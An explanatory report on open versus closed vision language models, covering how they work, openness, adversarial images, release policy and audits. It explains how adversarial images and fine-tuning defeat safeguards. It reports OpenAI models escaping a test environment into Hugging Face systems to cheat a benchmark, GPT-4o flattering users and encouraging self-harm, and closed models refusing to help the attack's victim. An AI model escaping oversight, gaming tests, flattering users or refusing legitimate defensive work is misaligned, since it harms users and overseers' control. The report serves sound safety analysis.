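# Open and proprietary vision language models: outside scrutiny, repair of flaws and resistance to attack

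## How vision language models work and what can be open about them

A vision language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photo of a train timetable and ask when the next train to Lisbon leaves, or a screenshot and ask which button to press. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images, so they are VLMs. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep them on their own servers and sell access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release models that anyone can download. A few, mostly universities and non-profits, also publish the training data and code.

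Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which of these arrangements is safest. Outsiders who have the model itself can look for flaws, either to repair them or to exploit them in an attack. How much they can do depends on which parts the developer has published and what those parts do.

### From a photograph to an answer

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A 1,536 by 1,152 pixel photograph of a bicycle against a wall is therefore stored as about 5.3 million numbers, none of which means "bicycle" on its own. The front half of a VLM converts these numbers into a form a language model can use.

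AMALIA-VL, a VLM for European Portuguese, is a good example because its design is ordinary. *AMALIA-VL* (Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first cuts the picture into square tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole, to keep both the fine detail and the overall layout. Each tile is 384 pixels wide, so the bicycle picture yields twelve tiles. The model then divides each tile into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

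The patches go into the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into lists of numbers called features. The encoder compares the patches with one another in layer after layer, so the features for a patch showing part of a tyre reflect both the tyre and the bicycle around it.

Encoders of this kind learn from captions. OpenAI established the approach in 2021 with CLIP, which it trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training pushed them to give similar numbers to a picture and its caption, and dissimilar numbers to a picture and a mismatched caption. Google's SigLIP, from 2023, uses the same idea with a simpler scoring rule. AMALIA-VL uses SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2. After such training, the features of the bicycle photo are already close to those of the words "a bicycle leaning on a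 wall", which is most of what a language model needs.

Most vision language models need a connector, a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers of a fixed length. The connector, which has two layers in AMALIA-VL, converts the image features into lists of that length. The language model then receives these visual tokens followed by the tokens of the user's question, and produces the answer one token at a time, as it would for text alone. Some connectors also reduce the number of visual tokens. In Molmo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, the connector merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one token (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Molmo2*).

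Training joins the parts in stages. Glória-Silva and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 500,000 captioned images. They then trained all three parts together on 4.7 million examples, including questions, documents and charts. In the last stage, they used about 300,000 examples to teach the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. This stage included the safety training, which taught the model to refuse certain sexual requests and images. Those refusals are stored in the same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does) as the model's other abilities.

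The first stage costs little because the two large parts are already trained, which is also why so many VLMs use the same encoders. LLaVA, the 2023 research model whose layout most later designs copied, used CLIP, as did the first Molmo. PaliGemma and Gemma 3 from Google and DeepSeek-VL2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek used SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP are free to download and work well, so few teams have a reason to spend money on a new encoder. Sharing encoders also helps attackers, because anyone who studies one encoder learns something about every model that contains it.

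Some VLMs are built differently. Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2026, has no vision encoder inside it. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that a separate program replaces every block of 16 by 16 pixels with one code from a list of 131,072. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes, which the language model has to learn like the words of a new language. The program learned to reproduce pixels, whereas CLIP learned to match images with captions, so the language model has to work out what the codes mean by itself. The compression also loses detail. The losses relative to an older version that uses four times as many codes per picture were largest on charts, medical images and documents. Google's Gemma 4 12B instead feeds raw image patches to the language model through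 a simple projection.

### What a developer can publish

A VLM consists of several trained parts, so "open" can mean many things. A developer can publish the weights, the training code, and the images and captions from which the model learned to handle pictures. It can separately publish the far larger body of text from which the language model learned to write. It can also publish the recipe, which specifies what data was used, in what order and with what settings. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, let researchers find out when a behaviour first appeared, and a developer can publish these too. Xu and colleagues add values to this list. They published a charter that sets out how Apertus should behave, and they used it in training.

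A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe. Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek-VL2, have weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. In this report, a closed (or proprietary) model is one whose weights the developer does not release. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are closed, and their developers also withhold the training data, code and recipe.

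| Model | Weights | Vision data, code and recipe | Language model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | no | no | no |
| Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek-VL2 | yes | no | no |
| Molmo 2 (4B and 8B) | yes | yes | no |
| Molmo 2-O (7B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B and 70B) | yes | yes | yes |

These labels apply to individual models rather than companies. The catalogue of Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision tools, lists 102 VLMs, 39 with downloadable weights, and includes both open and closed models from several developers. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026 but withheld those of Qwen4 Max. Google releases Gemma's weights for free but sells access to Gemini. Meta released both Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder in October.

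Apertus 1.5 is about as open as any model so far. Its developers released the final models, a copy from each stage of the later training, the code, and a public list of every training dataset with its version and licence. Users must still accept a use policy before downloading, which gives the developers a way to reach them with updates.

Molmo 2 is hard to classify because its three versions are not equally open. They are labelled 4B, 7B and 8B, for their size in billions of weights. Ai2 published the weights of all three and the image and video data it had collected, and later released the training code. But the 4B and 8B versions use Qwen 3 as their language model, and Alibaba has never released the text on which it trained Qwen 3. People outside Alibaba can therefore retrace how these two models learned to handle images, but not how they learned language. Only the 7B version, Molmo 2-O,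 uses Ai2's own Olmo, whose training text is public. Ai2's *Molmo 2* (2025) accordingly uses "fully open" only for the model flow of that version, while the paper by Clark and colleagues applies it to the whole family. Glória-Silva and colleagues put models like the 4B and 8B versions in a separate class between open-weight and open-source, which seems to me an accurate description.

Full openness came with lower performance. Averaged over the video benchmarks that Clark and colleagues ran, the fully open Molmo 2-O scored 59.7 and the 8B version 63.1. About two thirds of the difference came from long videos (59.2 against 64.1), while the scores on short videos were within two points of each other. The models differ in size as well as in language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, but Xu and colleagues also write that fully open models trail open-weight ones.

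Models described as "fully open" can still depend on data or models that are not open. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, and Google never released the training images of SigLIP 2, so AMALIA-VL, which its makers call fully open, contains an encoder that no outsider could rebuild from the original data. The Apertus team captioned some of its images with open-weight VLMs, whose own training data may be unknown. Clark and colleagues stress that they built their datasets without closed VLMs, yet for one set of 140,000 questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers from written captions, which human annotators then accepted or reworked. Claude never received the videos, so the claim holds in the sense they intend, but some of the text still came from a closed model. Ai2 licenses Molmo 2 for almost any use, but warns that some of the third-party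 training data is for academic and non-commercial research only.

### The quarrel over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. Many companies call any downloadable model "open source", and the OSI objects to this usage.

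By that standard, most famous "open" models fail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. (The ten criteria printed beside this finding are those of the OSI's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data at all. Even the advocates of openness mix the two up.)

Meta, which for years described its Llama models as open source, told the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in 2024 that there is no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions do not fit modern models. Meta has a point, because almost everyone who adapts a model fine-tunes it, meaning that they train the existing weights further on new data instead of starting from scratch. For fine-tuning, the weights play the role that source code plays for a programmer. Other critics find the OSI too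 lenient. They argue that finding out what a model absorbed requires the data itself, not just a description of it. A researcher whose talk appears in the OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* guessed that a room full of people would give a dozen different answers on what "open AI" means.

The companies' usage blurs the distinction that matters most for safety, between being able to change a model and also being able to check its training data. A person with Qwen's weights can change the model's behaviour but cannot check whether a given photograph was in the training set, while a person with Apertus can do both. "Open-weight" names exactly what the developer released, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* now lists "open-weight and Open Source AI" as two things.

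### Black-box access, white-box access and altered images

The kind of access a person has also affects what they can do with a model. Black-box access, which paying users of a closed model have, means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and everything the model computes on the way to an answer. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. A company can also grant it to an auditor, for instance, without publishing anything.

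The difference is clearest with adversarial images, which someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model err. With white-box access, an attacker can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the image would bring the model closer to the wrong answer. The full set of these directions is called the gradient. Following it in many small steps produces an image that looks unchanged but from which the model computes quite different features. With black-box access, the attacker has no gradient and must either estimate one from a great many queries or prepare the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

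Researchers need a rule for how much alteration counts as slight, and they usually set a perturbation budget. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, the budget *ε* demands that

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*.

A common budget is 16/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A shift of 16 is about six per cent of the scale, enough to leave a faint grain on smooth surfaces such as sky but hard to spot on grass or gravel. The budget does not limit how many values change, so an attacker may shift all 442,368 colour values in a single tile of 384 by 384 pixels. A result obtained at 16/255 is weak evidence of what would happen under a stricter budget such as 4/255, and attack rates from studies with different budgets are not directly comparable.

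### How far open models trailed in late 2026

In December 2026, the leading open-weight models were months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, the benefits and risks of releasing them would matter less. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

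A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. This measure also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer by an unknown amount.

Other estimates are similar. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most downloadable models, put the lag at two to five months in its Fall 2026 report, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The four methods use partly overlapping data, so the estimates are not fully independent, but none is as long as a year.

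But open models trail by much more on some tests than on others, which the averages don't show. In figures relayed by 凤凰网, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, compared with 74% for the leader. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most open models scored under 10%.

Images may be another weak spot for open-weight models. In the vision tests that Roboflow updated on 27 November 2026, the best of them, Muse Spark Open, came 30th of 51, while GPT-6.2 Astra led with 78.0%. That is a much worse result than a three-month delay would suggest, but the rank probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have many versions of their models, and versions with similar scores can take up many places above a rival. The tests also cover only two skills, finding objects in a picture and reading text in it,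 and Kimi K3.1 Pro does not appear in Roboflow's catalogue.

Still, a model could be close behind in general and far behind on pictures. General indexes lean heavily on text, code and mathematics, which depend mainly on the language model. A better language model cannot recover small print that the encoder or the connector has already lost. Skill at locating things also depends on training data made for the purpose, which only some developers collect. For Molmo 2, Clark and colleagues gathered hundreds of thousands of pointing examples. On a test of finding the exact spot of an object or event in a video, the 8B version scored 38.4 against 20.0 for Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, but on the general video average it trailed Gemini by 63.1 to 70.0.

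The cause may sometimes be even more trivial. In Portuguese tests by Glória-Silva and colleagues, two open-weight models did about equally well overall, but on a task that required locating a described object, GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 86.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.2. Qwen3-VL reads documents and charts well, so it can probably locate objects too. It more likely wrote its coordinates in a format that the scoring program was not set up to read.

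## Three positions on releasing model weights

In July 2026, American AI companies split publicly over open weights. The Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting them. Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed at once. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed it.

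Commercial interest partly explains these positions. Nvidia gains from every additional model that runs on its chips, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that nobody else can run. David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, has warned that closed labs could use safety rules to keep competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But the letter that OpenAI later signed came out two days after that article, so commercial interest doesn't reliably predict a company's position. It also doesn't show that the company's argument is wrong.

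The dispute over releasing weights is about the most capable models. Some people think openness itself makes models safer, others think developers can protect the public better by keeping the weights, and others think developers should open their models gradually, as evidence of safety comes in. Hardly anyone wants every model open or every model closed. Nvidia wrote that the world needs both kinds, and Anthropic denies ever having asked for a ban on open weights.

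### The case that openness makes models safer

The signatories of the July letter argue that no single developer can think of every way a model might fail, so they want many outside researchers to examine models, find vulnerabilities and build safeguards. They write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from letting independent researchers examine the training data and checkpoints as well as the weights, rather than from taking a developer's word. In its best example, researchers from Arb Research and several universities used the training text and intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, an Ai2 language model, to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make a model look more capable than it is. The weights alone would not have been enough, because the researchers had to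 search the text. The same check on a VLM would require its training images.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) go further in *Apertus*, which covers the first, text-only version of the Swiss model. They write that full publication "enables audits at every step" of development, from the choice of data to the final safety training. The charter that Xu and colleagues published also lets an auditor tell whether a refusal is a fault or something the developers intended. But developers can publish principles without publishing weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for closed models. Apertus's developers also published the data and code they used to train the model to follow the charter's principles.

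Another premise is that closed models concentrate power in their developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour and what outsiders can study. When the developer retires a model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Its filters can also block research that needs unfiltered output, such as simulations of how people insult one another online. Dependence on a few models also means that one flaw can affect thousands of products, as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected computers with Intel and ARM-based processors.

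That last point is weaker for VLMs than for language models. Free access has created a monoculture of its own, because so many open VLMs use the same encoders, CLIP and SigLIP.

Finally, defenders may need a model that no provider can switch off or restrict. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help. According to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, its staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, so the stolen passwords in the logs were not sent to an outside provider. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called the episode a clear example of how open models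 increase safety in his newsletter, The Batch.

Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is a good example of why defenders want models under their own control. The case has little to do with inspection, since Hugging Face needed the model to run without a provider's filters and did not need to understand its weights. A closed developer could meet much of this need by exempting vetted defenders from its filters, although those defenders would still have to send their logs outside their own organization.

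Supporters of openness disagree about how much a developer has to publish. The July letter asks only for freedom to release weights. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi welcomed them but told GeekWire that meaningful progress also needs open data. The difference matters because some premises of the safety argument hold only for fully open models.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the many-eyes argument

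The signatories write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". This claim draws on two older ideas from computer security, and neither applies straightforwardly to a trained model.

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret. This is practical because many people know the method and it is slow to change, whereas a key is short and quick to replace. Cryptographers therefore publish their methods and invite others to break them. The US standards agency chose AES, the cipher that protects most web traffic today, after a public contest in which rival teams attacked one another's designs.

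A VLM has nothing that corresponds to a cryptographic key. Its abilities and its refusals are in the same weights, so a developer who publishes the weights keeps nothing secret. A developer who withholds them is treating the whole model as the key. The weights are poorly suited to that role because there are billions of them, which makes them expensive to replace after a theft, and because a similar model that anyone can download may reveal part of what they contain.

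Kerckhoffs's principle requires a design that would remain secure if published, which is not a reason to publish a weak one. If nobody knows how to build a model that meets this standard, all current models fall short of it, but the principle doesn't settle whether a developer should release one.

How well the principle fits also depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to describe a picture on a web page that a stranger has altered to mislead the model. The stranger is an outsider, like the enemy in Kerckhoffs's essay. A defence that works only while the stranger lacks the weights is fragile, and researchers who test such defences usually assume the attacker knows everything about the model. But in cases of misuse, the attacker is the person running the model. This is closer to copy protection on a film than to a cipher, because the buyer's player must be able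 to unlock the disc, and a determined buyer can take the player apart.

The many-eyes argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay about the operating system Linux, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". One user reports a crash, another reads the code and finds the faulty line, and a third writes a correction that everyone can check. Even in software, this works only if somebody examines the code. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web relied on for encryption, before researchers found it in 2014.

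Suppose a VLM reads the handwritten sevens on photographed receipts as ones. Any user can discover this without the weights, but a researcher who has them can also investigate whether the vision encoder lost the stroke that distinguishes the two digits or the language model failed to use it. That is a real advantage, but the weights contain no faulty line of code to correct. The usual repair is to fine-tune the model on more receipts, which changes many weights at once and may make the model worse at reading something else. Nobody can confirm by reading the new weights that only the handling of sevens has changed, so someone has to run all the tests again.

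The many-eyes argument therefore holds fairly well for finding a model's flaws, less well for explaining them, and poorly for repairing them. Releasing weights gives outsiders better tools for examining a model, but open models don't necessarily have more people looking for flaws. Popular closed models have hundreds of millions of users, who find faults by using them.

The argument fits fully open models best, because people can read their training data and code. They can find a wrong caption in the data or a mistake in the script that prepares the images, and these are bugs in Raymond's sense. Both ideas from security therefore support Ai2 and the Apertus team more than they support companies that release only weights.

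Hugging Face makes a related case in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It divides software security into finding a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and distributing the fix. In a closed project, one company does all four and becomes a single point of failure. Hugging Face adds that secrecy protects less than it used to, because AI can now help decode programs distributed without their source code. This argument applies to the software in a router, which an attacker can buy and take apart. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders see only its answers. Secrecy could still fail to protect the model because someone steals the weights or because attacks prepared on open models also work on closed ones, but not because AI can decode software.

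### The case for closed release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known proponent of the opposite view, arguing that once the weights are out, a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of what releasing weights changes, beginning with a list of how open-weight models differ from closed ones. The team, which includes researchers from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, does not oppose open weights and wants to make open-weight models safer.

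They start with safeguards outside the model. A company that runs a VLM on its own servers can screen every incoming picture and question with one program and every answer with another. It can also publish these filters with the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

Safeguards inside the model are harder to bypass, but users can still fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

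Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how releasing weights prevents a developer from recalling a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. People outside the company noticed, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working.

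Closed developers can also monitor how people use their models. They can check who their customers are, notice when fifty new accounts upload variants of one altered picture, and block those accounts. Nobody can monitor the use of an open-weight model this way, and researchers find it hard even to estimate how many copies are in use and for what.

Open models also have longer supply chains. One organisation may train the language model, another add vision, a third compress the result and a fourth fine-tune it for hospitals, each in a different country. Any of them could introduce a hidden behaviour, and it would be hard to find out afterwards which one did. VLMs are especially prone to this problem because developers often build them from other organisations' parts, as Ai2 did with the 8B Molmo 2.

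Amodei doubts that openness always helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he writes that capable models might soon let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020. He wants rigorous tests of both open and closed models before release to settle the question.

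The argument for keeping weights closed has weak points too. The powers that Casper and colleagues describe protect people only if the company uses them well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both search software for vulnerabilities, so a provider that watches its users still has to guess their intentions. In the Hugging Face case, closed models refused requests from the victim of an attack.

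Closed models can also be tampered with if their developers sell fine-tuning as a service, as many do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards of both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, reject a customer or withdraw the service, which a developer cannot do once it has released the weights.

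The GPT-4o episode partly supports both sides. Outsiders found the flaw, as supporters of openness would predict, but they did so without the weights, and OpenAI was then able to fix it quickly because it had central control of the model.

Amodei does not support a ban on open-weight models. He agrees that they can widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but he rejects the claim that they necessarily make AI safer. He asks for mandatory testing, tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of better ones on an industrial scale.

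### Marginal risk

A closed developer can prevent misuse only of its own model. If an attacker can get equally good help from a search engine, or from an open-weight model that appears three months later, withholding the weights achieves little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much harm a release would add to what closed models and existing tools already allow. They call this the marginal risk:

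marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

A stalker could use a VLM that can work out where a holiday photo was taken to find a victim. The marginal risk of releasing such a model is smaller than all the stalking it might assist, because stalkers can already use reverse image search, compare the background with street-level photographs, or ask a closed VLM. That risk could still be large if closed VLMs refuse such requests and their developers block people who keep trying, but it is small if a little persuasion gets round the refusals. Because the risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe.

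The result can even be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), prepared with help from experts from about 30 countries, described a "high-level consensus" that this is the right way to judge openness.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the harm they already do and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the open model adds, estimates how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked left this analysis incomplete.

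They worked through two cases themselves. For programs that find software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in February 2024. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it to be considerable, because people without special skills could use an open image generator (which is not a VLM) that someone else had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Nobody could recall the weights in either case, but the judgements differed because the attackers' alternatives and the available defences differed.

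The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also depends heavily on the baseline. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such a standard shifts as new models are released. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, ten releases can each pass because they add only a little risk, although together they add a great deal.

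The low estimate for software vulnerabilities is also out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for vulnerabilities, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Some commentators warned of disaster if criminals obtained the model.

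Nathan Lambert, who supports open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought these warnings were exaggerated. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked. His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he thought had reached the same level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign of new harm. He treated the warnings as a testable prediction and expected it to prove wrong.

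Within weeks, the industry faced a rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which it called "Black October". Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by what he wrote, "but I'm nervous about it", and he doubts that "fine" was the right word for what will be an expensive change in how companies handle software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He notes that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

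His caution seems right. A month without visible harm was too short a test, but a wave of disclosures does not measure the marginal risk of open weights either, because defenders also disclose flaws and closed models also find them. The bigger problem for Lambert's case is how quickly open models catch up. In an earlier Interconnects article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a blessing that open models reproduce a closed lab's capabilities 6 to 18 months later, because the delay gives people time to see what is coming. By December 2026, the delay was only about three months by Raschka's count.

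### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer tries to learn what effects a model has before releasing its weights in full, a step that cannot be reversed. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the model in four sizes over nine months and looked for signs of misuse after each release.

Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, describes a current version of staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). A developer can first offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use. It can then let customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines, or give vetted defenders early access, before finally releasing the weights. At each step the company proposes to "choose the most open option the evidence supports", and it acknowledges that a model too risky to open today may be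 safe to open once defences have improved.

The relevant evidence includes which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what it does after someone has removed its safeguards. It also includes conditions outside the model, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. Defenders have to work with capable models to prepare for them, but widening access also lets in more attackers. Thinking Machines acknowledges this tension and adds that the stages must move quickly, because lessons about this year's models may be of little use next year.

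In July the company applied its approach to Inkling, an open-weight model that accepts images and sound. Its staff tested the model on dangerous knowledge, on misuse, and on harmful requests in 17 languages, paired with similar harmless ones. Four outside organisations received early access, and a fine-tuning study tested the worst the model could do. The company also considered whether image input might make harmful knowledge easier to apply. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Petropoulos and colleagues object to using existing models as the baseline, though Thinking Machines itself says that passing this test is not sufficient. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company first released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, as a preview and planned to release its weights after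 testing.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), researchers at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, take the stricter position that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. More capable models would have to meet tougher conditions. In their shorter article, they add that some weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes.

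The two proposals would lead to different decisions when the evidence is thin, as it often is, even though they sound alike. The stricter rule would keep the weights closed, while the Thinking Machines formula leaves more to the developer's judgement. Özcan and colleagues see that as the main gap because, without a common standard, one company may consider a model too dangerous to open while another publishes an equivalent one after minimal testing.

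Staged release also has difficulties. People who know a company is watching will not act as they would unobserved, so a trial period without incidents is weak evidence about what happens after release. A fine-tuning study helps, but it reveals only what the testers think to try. Restricting weights to verified users may not work for long either. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies were circulating freely within about a week.

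The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* presents staged release as one tool among many. The institute's researchers rate two others among the most important: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and audits in which the auditors can modify the model as an attacker would. A fully open developer could do both without staging its release. Even the Apertus team, which publishes almost everything, tested its model by hand before release, including for hostile instructions hidden in images and other media.

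### Where the disagreement is factual

The dispute is partly about values, such as how much power a few companies should have, but much of the rest depends on things researchers can measure.

A company can give an auditor white-box access to a model under contract without publishing the weights, and some questions can't be answered from weights without the training data. Both points count against the assumption behind the inspection argument, that outsiders need published weights to examine a model properly. The more access closed developers give independent auditors in practice, beyond what an ordinary customer gets, the weaker the safety case for publication.

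How long users remain exposed to a flaw matters more than how many people can fix it. A closed developer can replace its model for everyone overnight if it admits the problem. Anyone can repair a copy of an open-weight model, but the people running old copies have to hear of the repair and install it.

Both sides accept that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models. They disagree about how much an attacker gains by removing them, compared with tricking a closed model or paying for its fine-tuning service. VLMs also raise the question of how much white-box access helps an attacker prepare an adversarial image.

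Keeping a model closed also may not protect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If they can, an open release could harm people who never use open models. Supporters of closed release would take that as a reason to restrict open models, while supporters of openness would take it as proof that secrecy offers little protection.

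## What outside auditors can examine in open and closed models

An AI audit checks a model against criteria set in advance, such as describing photographs of all groups of people equally well. If an auditor suspects that a VLM links Black people with crime, black-box access is enough to show that the link exists. White-box access helps the auditor find where in the model the link arises, and the training data may show where it came from.

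### One question at three levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send the model comparable photographs of different people and count the answers. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports such a test of CLIP-style models trained on two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M (about 400 million pairs) and LAION-2B-en (about 2 billion). The researchers showed each model the same portraits and had it choose among fixed labels, which included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller collection chose "criminal" for 21.2% of the Black women, and the other model did so for 41.3%. The forced choice probably exaggerates the problem, since a VLM that can answer freely will rarely use the word "criminal". But both models chose from the same labels, so the difference between them needs another explanation.

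Counting a model's answers about portraits won't explain why they are skewed. In a full VLM, the vision encoder may turn the portraits into skewed features, or the language model may misinterpret good ones. With a closed product, the auditor can't even be sure whether the model or a filter around it produced the answer.

White-box access allows a more direct test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a language model that may be flattering its users' politics. The auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the probe fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter them, which is stronger evidence against flattery than many harmless answers. A similar probe for race would almost certainly succeed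 on pictures of faces. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced another large image collection, found that models trained on pictures with blurred faces still classified race and gender well above chance. The auditor would therefore have to alter the model's internal features that encode race and check whether the word "criminal" becomes less likely.

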